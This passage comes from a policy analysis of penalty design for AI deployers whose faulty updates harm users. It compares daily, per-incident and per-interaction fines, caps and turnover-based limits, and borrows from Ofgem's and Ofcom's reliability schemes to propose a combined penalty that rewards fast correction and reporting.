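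The limit in Yonkers applied to the daily fine, not the total. Once the fine reached $1 million a day, each further day of delay would have cost the city another $1 million.

### How a cap on the total removes the reason to hurry

Under the Amsterdam order on Grok, a company that owes €100,000 every day reaches the €10 million cap on the total on day 100. After that, further delay adds nothing to the penalty unless the court issues a new order.

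The incentive can disappear before the deployer reaches the cap. Suppose the deployer in the example faces $50,000 a day up to a cap of $1 million, which it would reach on day 20. If it finds the fault on day 15, it already owes $750,000. An eight-day patch would normally add $400,000 in penalties, but the cap reduces that to $250,000. Including the $20,000 cost of the patch itself, patching costs $270,000 and a rollback costs $300,000, so the deployer patches and the fault runs until day 23.

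A cap protects a company from ruin over one mistake, and it may make a court more willing to impose the full daily rate. A law meant to cover longer failures needs a higher cap relative to its daily rate.

### Penalties too small to matter

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). That is about $185 million a day, or $128,000 a minute. Some of the laws below would not apply to Anthropic, but its revenue gives a sense of scale.

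| Maximum penalty | Time in which Anthropic took in that much revenue |
|---|---|
| California AI Transparency Act, $5,000 a day | 2 seconds |
| New York AI companion law, $15,000 a day | 7 seconds |
| California SB 53, $1 million per violation | 8 minutes |
| FRONTIER Act, $10 million a day for disobeying an emergency order | 78 minutes |

Comparing these sums with revenue makes them look less important than they are. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the same quarter. A penalty only has to exceed what the company saves by delaying a rollback, and a rollback would rarely cost a company all of its revenue. A $1 million penalty could easily be enough to get a large company to switch off a minor feature.

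But the savings from delay grow with the size of the system. If the assistant in the example had 100 million conversations a day instead of 200,000, and its costs grew in proportion, the marginal penalty needed for a rollback would rise from $35,000 to $17.5 million a day. Even the FRONTIER Act's top rate, applied to one continuing violation, would be less than that.

### Fixed sums and shares of turnover

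Legislators can adjust the cap for a company's size by setting it as a share of turnover. Article 99 of the EU AI Act limits fines for most breaches of the act to €15 million or 3% of turnover. The table applies these limits to three hypothetical companies. The last column shows when each would reach its cap if a legislature combined the limits with a penalty of €50,000 a day, which the act does not do.

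| Annual turnover | €15 million as a share of turnover | 3% of turnover | Cap under Article 99 | Cap reached at €50,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €10 million (small company) | 150% | €300,000 | €300,000 | Day 6 |
| €1 billion | 1.5% | €30 million | €30 million | Day 600 |
| €50 billion | 0.03% | €1.5 billion | €1.5 billion | After 82 years |

A fixed cap of €15 million could bankrupt the smallest company but would barely affect the largest. The percentage cap solves that problem, but the small company reaches its limit within a week and then has no reason to hurry. For the largest company, the daily rate is trivial however high the cap.

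Scaling the daily rate with turnover as well solves this problem. If the rate is a share *d* of average daily turnover and the cap is a share *c* of annual turnover, companies of every size reach their caps after 365 × *c*/*d* days. With a daily rate of 5%, the most that the European Commission could charge Microsoft, and a cap of 10%, the highest fine under Britain's Online Safety Act, a company would reach its cap in two years.

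Turnover is an imperfect measure for AI companies because it can change quickly. Article 101 of the EU act bases its percentage on the preceding financial year. Anthropic's revenue was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and twelve times that a year later. Three percent of a year's revenue would be $168 million at the earlier rate and about $2 billion at the later one. A company with a popular free product may also have little turnover compared with the harm it could do.

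An authority also needs to know the turnover. Griffiths told a House of Lords committee in a letter that Ofcom has already determined the relevant worldwide revenue of the big companies it regulates, because it needed those figures to set their fees. An AI authority that charged fees in the same way would have the figures before any failure began.

### Fines that nobody collects

The size of a penalty matters little if the company never pays. Ofcom, for example, had collected less than 2% of its Online Safety Act fines by October 2026.

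If a company has assets in Britain, Ofcom can get a court judgment and send bailiffs to seize them. If it doesn't, Ofcom may have to hire investigators abroad to find out who runs the company and what it owns, and then hope that a foreign court will recognize the British judgment. Griffiths writes that some providers have deliberately set up in places where the company register requires little information.

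Raising the rate can make up for a low chance of detection, but a company that nobody can force to pay will ignore £50 million as easily as £1 million. Ofcom has asked Parliament for the power to seek a court order blocking a service from Britain, or cutting off its British income, for not paying a fine, even if the service is no longer in breach.

Fines are likely to be easier to collect from the largest AI companies, because they have offices, customers and bank accounts in the countries that might fine them. Collection is likely to be hardest from small firms that run downloadable models from abroad, including some of the sites that turn photographs of people into fake nude images.

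### Whether high penalties drive out lawful features

A very high penalty per use can also make a company give up a useful product. Suppose a photo editor earns two cents per edit and its filters miss one unlawful image in every million edits. If the company is certain to pay $500,000 per unlawful image, the expected penalty is 50 cents per edit, so it will close the editor. It would keep the editor open only if the penalty were below $20,000 per image. Closing it is the right result if each unlawful image does more than $20,000 of harm, but wasteful if the harm is much smaller, especially since users may value the tool at more than two cents an edit.

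Captain Compliance's *xAI Challenges Minnesota's “Nudify” App Ban*, a post by a privacy software company, raises the same concern. It warns that companies may block broad categories of legitimate content if the law gives them no credit for good-faith safeguards. There is some evidence from Illinois that companies react this way. Sony launched its Aibo robot dog in the United States in 2018 but did not sell it in Illinois, because the dog recognizes faces and might have fallen under the state's biometric law. That was five years before *Cothron*, so the counting of every scan as a violation cannot have been the reason. The risk of paying $1,000 or $5,000 per violation may have been enough, or Sony may have found it impractical to get written consent from everyone whose face the dog scanned.

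Defenders of high penalties can reply that courts and prosecutors keep the totals reasonable. The Minnesota law sets only a maximum, and a state attorney general can choose to sue only over serious failures. Even in Illinois, where private plaintiffs bring the cases, the *Cothron* majority noted that damages are discretionary. Crowell & Moring's *Ill. BIPA Rulings Highlight Safety Valve for Defendants* (2023) reports that the majority quoted an earlier decision saying a judge could set damages that compensate the plaintiffs and deter future violations "without destroying a defendant's business." National Law Review reports that four months after *Cothron*, a federal judge cited this language in throwing out a $228 million biometric award and ordering a new trial on damages.

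Court reductions often come years after the company has had to decide what to do, and they are hard to predict. In *Montera*, a consumer class action, a trial judge cut potential damages of $91 million to $8.3 million. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit told the judge to reconsider under the *Wakefield* test, without saying which figure was closer to the right one (Inside Class Actions' *Ninth Circuit Gives Plaintiffs Second Chance at $91 Million in Statutory Damages* (2024)). A cautious company might withdraw a lawful feature for fear of the larger figure, and a company that expects the smaller one might keep a harmful feature running.

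Reducing large totals can also defeat the purpose of counting each unlawful use. If judges cut every enormous total to what the company can survive, the penalty depends on the company's finances rather than on how many people it harmed. Suppose a company expects any total above $50 million to be reduced to $50 million. At $500,000 per unlawful use, it reaches that amount after 100 uses, perhaps within the first hour, and then has no financial reason to stop. At $500 per use, it would take 100,000 uses to reach $50 million, so a rollback on the first day could still save the company most of the penalty.

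## Combining the counts to reward fast correction

British regulators already make electricity and broadband companies pay according to how long a failure lasts and how many customers it affects. An AI law could borrow from their schemes to give deployers a reason to look for faults, contain them quickly and report them.

### Minutes without power

Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain, has adjusted the income of local electricity networks according to their reliability since April 2002. Its Interruptions Incentive Scheme measures how many customers in every 100 lose power in a year, and how many minutes the average customer goes without it. Power cuts shorter than three minutes do not count. Ofgem's *Annex O SP Manweb plc Special Conditions Proposed Tracked Changes* (2025), a set of licence terms, uses the same basic formula for both measures:

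payment = (target − actual) × rate

A company may collect more from its customers if it beats its target and must collect less if it misses. Ofgem also multiplies the result by a factor to share gains and losses between the company and its customers.

In South West England, the rate is £199,000 for each interruption per 100 customers. National Grid's *Key performance targets* shows that the region had 64.17 interruptions per 100 customers in 2025–26, against a target of 51.4. That excess costs the company about £2.5 million before the sharing factor.

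The rate for duration in the same region is £625,000 for each minute of supply the average customer loses. Suppose a fault cuts off a tenth of the region's customers. The regional average rises by one minute every ten minutes, so the company loses £3.75 million an hour. If engineers reconnect half of those customers, the loss falls to £1.875 million an hour. Unlike a simple per-day penalty, a charge like this rewards partial containment.

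Each minute saved is worth £625,000 to the company whether it is above or below its target, until it reaches the cap on rewards (£13.1 million a year) or penalties (£21.9 million).

Ofgem sets the rates by estimating how much customers value an uninterrupted supply. For the period starting in April 2028, Ofgem's *ED3 Sector Specific Methodology Decision* (2026) values lost electricity at £24,040 per megawatt-hour. A home that normally uses half a kilowatt-hour each hour therefore loses about £12 of value for every hour without power.

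Reliability was improving before the scheme began and continued to improve afterwards. In 2001–02, the last year without the scheme, there were 89.49 interruptions per 100 customers, and the average customer lost 88.94 minutes of supply, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 21 October 2002 vol 391 c67W* (2002). The table shows the changes that Ofgem (2003) and Ofgem (2005) reported. Its last row compounds yearly figures from *British Gas Trading Limited*, a 2015 decision on an energy supplier's appeal against Ofgem's targets.

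| Period | Interruptions | Minutes lost per customer |
|---|---|---|
| About ten years before the scheme | −11% | At least −30% |
| First three years of the scheme | −16% | −16% |
| 2002–03 to 2012–13 | −29% | −40% |

In the last period, minutes lost fell by more than interruptions did, so the average interruption became about 16% shorter, and companies seem to have restored power faster. However, more than 40% of the fall in minutes lost came in a single year, when two groups of companies improved sharply, and Ofgem linked improvements of that kind to takeovers. Minutes lost had also fallen by at least 30% in the decade before the scheme. All 14 companies joined at once, so there was no comparison group. The figures are consistent with the scheme having sped up restoration, but they do not show by how much.

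Italy also rewards and penalizes electricity distributors for reliability. Cambini, Croce and Fumagalli (2014), in *Output-based incentive regulation in electricity distribution*, found that areas with lower costs were better at earning rewards and avoiding penalties, because favorable local conditions helped with both. An AI authority could likewise end up rewarding favorable conditions if it expected faults in a companion chatbot and a coding assistant to be found equally fast.

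### Daily payments to customers

Under Ofcom's voluntary compensation scheme, broadband and landline companies pay customers directly. The payment for a delayed repair was £8 a day when the scheme started in April 2019, according to ISPreview's *Ofcom Raise UK Consumer Compensation Payments for Broadband ISP Woes* (2026), and has been £10.34 a day since April 2026 (Ofcom, 2026). A fault that leaves 1,000 customers without service therefore costs the company £10,340 for each day that payments are due.

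Customers must report the fault, and the payments start if the company has not fixed it after two full working days. Ofcom says the company usually owes the money even if something outside its control, such as extreme weather, caused the fault. After 30 days of payments, the company can give notice that it will stop paying in another 30 days, but it must then take reasonable steps to offer an alternative service. If it can't offer one, the payments continue.

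The first two working days serve as a kind of cure period. After that, every customer the company reconnects reduces what it owes. No published study appears to measure whether the scheme has shortened repairs.

The scheme also depends on customers noticing the fault, and chatbot users may not notice it. An AI authority therefore can't rely on user reports alone to start the count.

### The parts of a combined penalty

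Suppose that the assistant's 200,000 daily conversations come from 200,000 different users. The faulty update does $50,000 of harm a day, or an average of 25 cents per user. A careful company would find the fault by day 2, and the authority penalizes one unreported fault in four. A combined penalty could then look like this:

| Charge | Deployer reports promptly | Deployer stays silent and the authority finds out |
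|---|---|---|
| For the event | $100,000 | $400,000 |
| Per user of the faulty version per day, days 2 to 7 | $0.25 | $1 |
| Per user of the faulty version per day, after day 7 | $0.50 | $2 |

The event charge covers the $100,000 of harm done before a careful company would have noticed. Without it, a deployer that fixed every fault by day 2 would pay nothing and have less reason to test updates before releasing them.

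The daily charge rewards fast correction and falls when the deployer moves users to a safe version. The authority would count users of the faulty version instead of harmful answers, because a deployer can log which version each person used without anyone reading the conversations. A filter that blocks harmful answers does not change the number of users, so the authority should lower the rate if a random sample shows that the filter works.

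The daily charge starts when the deployer should have known of the fault, so a company cannot save money by failing to look. The authority should not use the deployer's own record to decide how quickly a careful company would find the fault, because a company could then get an easier standard by being slow. Ofgem similarly argued in the British Gas appeal that companies would have had a reason to stop improving if it had announced that it would base targets on the coming year's results.

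The rate doubles after day 7 because some harms get worse the longer a failure lasts. Electricity North West (2025), a network company, argues that Ofgem's value for lost electricity misses harms that occur only in long power cuts. Someone who relies on a companion chatbot for emotional support might similarly be harmed more by the tenth week of bad advice than by the first. But the doubling has the least support of any part of the design. The assistant in the example does the same harm every day, so the doubled rate overcharges its deployer.

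A deployer that reports promptly pays a quarter of the full rate, which matches the one-in-four chance of a penalty if it stays silent. In practice the discount would have to be slightly larger to make reporting cheaper than silence.

The daily charge pauses when the deployer declares the harm over, and ends once an independent assessor confirms it. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) note that evaluators may face conflicts of interest if the companies they assess pay them. The authority could avoid this by choosing the assessor and paying it with fees from all deployers. It could also keep the test secret. In Dave and colleagues' simulation, private tests brought scores closer to users' satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened the gap on a few. The simulation did not cover repairs, so it gives only weak support for secret tests here.

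### The same fault under four penalties

We compare the combined penalty with the three simple ones, which we multiply by four to allow for the one-in-four chance of paying. The simple penalties are then $2 million per incident, $200,000 per day, or $200 per harmful interaction. They count from the first day and include no discount for reporting.

The deployer finds the fault on day 10, or on day 2 if it has a monitor. The monitor costs $200,000 for each fault it finds, and its logs raise the chance of a penalty for an unreported fault to one in two. As before, the deployer can roll back for $300,000, patch the fault over eight days for $20,000, or spend $120,000 to divert 90% of users while it patches.

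| Penalty | Monitor's value to the deployer, before its cost | Deployer installs it? | Response to the fault | Cheaper to report or stay silent? | Harm to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per incident | −$500,000 | No | Patches only | Silent, by $1.5 million | $900,000 |
| Per day | $300,000 | Yes | Rolls back | Silent, by $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Per interaction | $260,000 | Yes | Diverts 90% and patches | Silent, by $280,000 | $140,000 |
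| Combined | $575,000 | Yes | Diverts 90% and patches | Report, by $155,000 | $140,000 |

Under the per-incident penalty, the monitor makes a $2 million penalty more likely without reducing its size. The deployer therefore does better without the monitor, and the fault runs for eighteen days.

Under the combined penalty, a deployer with a monitor pays $100,000 for the event. Diversion leaves 20,000 people on the faulty version, and for them the deployer pays $5,000 a day for five days and $10,000 a day for three. Diverting users and patching cost another $120,000, which brings the total to $275,000. Without a monitor, the deployer would have owed $550,000 in daily charges by the time it found the fault, and its total would be $850,000.

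The per-day penalty leads to the least harm, but the rollback it prompts costs the deployer $180,000 more than diversion and prevents only $40,000 more harm. The per-interaction and combined penalties lead to the same response, but under the combined penalty the deployer also reports the fault, so it can warn users openly and other companies can check their own systems.

The event charge also makes testing worth about as much to the deployer as it is to society. Suppose a test before release would cut the chance of this fault from 10% to 5%. Under the combined penalty, a fault costs the deployer $275,000, so the test is worth $13,750 per update to the deployer. The fault costs society $260,000 ($140,000 in harm and $120,000 for the response), so the test is worth $13,000 to society. Without the event charge, the test would be worth only $8,750 to the deployer.

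These results depend on how likely the authority is to find unreported faults. If that chance were only one in ten even with the monitor's logs, the deployer would save $93,000 by not reporting, so it would stay silent.

### When the developer caused the fault

The example assumes that the deployer controls its model, but many deployers rent one. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, point out that developers know their models' limits but not how others will use them, while deployers know how they will use a model but may not know its limits. They argue that the law should allocate responsibility according to what each company contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented.

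Splitting the whole penalty into fixed shares could leave neither company with enough reason to act. Suppose the developer pays 90% and the deployer 10%. Diverting most of its users on day 2 would save the deployer about $50,000 in penalties but cost it $100,000, so the deployer would leave them on the faulty version.

A better rule would divide the daily charge according to who can stop the harm. The developer would pay the event charge for a fault it introduced, and most of the daily charge until it gave deployers a safe version. After that, each deployer would pay the daily charge for its own users. If the developer offered the older, safe version on day 4 and a deployer switched on day 7, the deployer would pay the full daily charge for three days.

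Ofgem's scheme makes a similar distinction. When a fault on the national transmission grid cuts off homes, the interruptions do not count against the local company, and the minutes without power count at a tenth of their usual weight. The local company pays nothing for the fault itself but still gains a little by helping to restore power. A deployer waiting for a developer could likewise pay a tenth of the daily charge, which would give it some reason to warn users or switch off the riskiest features.

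Charging the developer also makes sense because it can often fix the problem for everyone at once. Trout and colleagues report that three model providers account for over 80% of deployments, so a defect in one model can reach the users of many companies. The developer's daily charge should therefore cover all those users.

This rule works only if deployers can return to a safe version of the model. The law could require developers to keep the previous version available for, say, 90 days after an update. Otherwise, a deployer's only way to stop the harm may be to switch off its product. A deployer that runs a downloaded model on its own computers controls which version it uses, so it should pay the full daily charge from the start.

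There is no good way to divide responsibility for faults that neither company would have caused alone. A developer's update might be harmless in most products but lead to dangerous advice when combined with one deployer's system prompt. The authority would have to estimate each company's share, and each would have a reason to blame the other instead of fixing the problem. The companies could agree on the shares by contract in advance, but a small deployer has little power to negotiate with a large developer.

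### Missing data

An authority may not know how many people used a faulty version. Ofgem had a similar problem. It spent the first year of its project defining what to measure and making companies' figures consistent, and worked on the incentives in the second. An AI authority could begin the same way, by requiring large deployers to record the number of users of each version every day. If a deployer could not produce the record, the authority could presume that everyone had used the faulty version, much as courts have counted unreported days of pollution against the polluter.

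Putting a price on the harm is harder. Researchers can ask people what they would pay to avoid an hour without electricity. But someone who has received flattering but harmful advice may have enjoyed it, and so would give a misleading answer to a similar question. Until better estimates exist, the rate per user would be largely a matter of judgment.

### Splitting and relabeling failures

The higher rate after day 7 gives a deployer a reason to report one long failure as several short ones. Suppose it owes daily charges for 15 days and has reported the fault. The daily charges come to $1.25 million for one failure, but $750,000 for three failures of five days each. Splitting the failure adds two event charges but still saves the deployer $300,000.

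Resuming the old count when the same fault returns would largely prevent this. Electricity companies have long had to record repeat failures. Ofgem (2001) defined every interruption as part of an incident and added a measure of customers whose power fails again. Ofgem's *RIIO-ED1 regulatory instructions and guidance* (2020) requires companies to report these repeat interruptions and also interruptions too short to count toward the incentive.

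Relabeling is harder to prevent. Ofgem counts planned power cuts at half weight, which gives a company a reason to call a cut planned, but an auditor can check whether it was. A deployer accused of running a sycophantic chatbot could say it designed the chatbot to be warm and encouraging. An assessor could sample the conversations, but would still need a legal standard for when encouragement becomes harmful. Until that standard exists, the combined penalty will work better for faults that are easier to define, such as exposing private data or editing photographs to undress people.

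### People who rely on the system

A penalty that rewards speed can push a deployer into a rollback that hurts people. Electricity companies face a related choice. Two of them told Ofgem that they sometimes leave customers without power for longer during the first repair to avoid a temporary fix that would need further work. Ofgem accepted that this happens, but still thought companies could reconnect people faster.

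The combined penalty reduces this problem by charging for each user. If a hospital depends on a feature of the new version, the deployer can leave the hospital's staff on it and move everyone else. The deployer would pay 25 cents a day for each person who stayed, or 50 cents after day 7. It would keep them on the new version if doing so was worth more to it than the charge.

The authority could also waive the charge for users who would be worse off after a rollback. Under Ofgem's rules for exceptional events, a company can ask to exclude part of an outage from its results if it shows that it did not contribute to the cause and took all appropriate steps to restore power quickly. Ofgem or an auditor must verify the claim. For a waiver, a deployer could similarly have to show that it had moved everyone it safely could.

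Waivers should be narrow. Some companies asked Ofgem for partial relief, such as a 50% reduction, during storms that fall short of its threshold for severe weather. Ofgem refused because the companies would then have less reason to restore power quickly.

People attached to a chatbot's personality may be distressed when it changes overnight, even if they keep paying. Nobody appears to have measured how often quick AI rollbacks hurt users, so an authority could not set a reliable charge for that harm. The authority could allow a gradual change for users who seem especially dependent, but those users may also be most at risk from the fault.

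### Small companies

The daily charge scales with a company's size, so a deployer with 2,000 users a day would initially owe $500 a day if it reported the fault. The event charge is a flat $100,000, which could ruin such a company over a fault that did $1,000 of harm in its first two days. The authority should therefore scale the event charge too. At 50 cents per daily user, it would still be $100,000 for the large deployer but $1,000 for the small one.

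Insurance may not cover the rest. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude some losses caused by failures at the companies that supply AI models, because one failure could produce claims from many customers at once. A small deployer could then be uninsured against a developer's fault, which is another reason to charge the developer for it. The authority could let the deployer pay in installments for the deployer's own faults.

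None of this solves the problem of a small company with a very popular free product. A two-person firm whose app had a million daily users would owe $250,000 a day even at the reduced rate. Paying in full would bankrupt it, while a cap low enough for it to survive might leave it no reason to hurry. An authority could deal with such a company more effectively by ordering it to switch off the faulty feature and asking app stores to remove the app if it refused.
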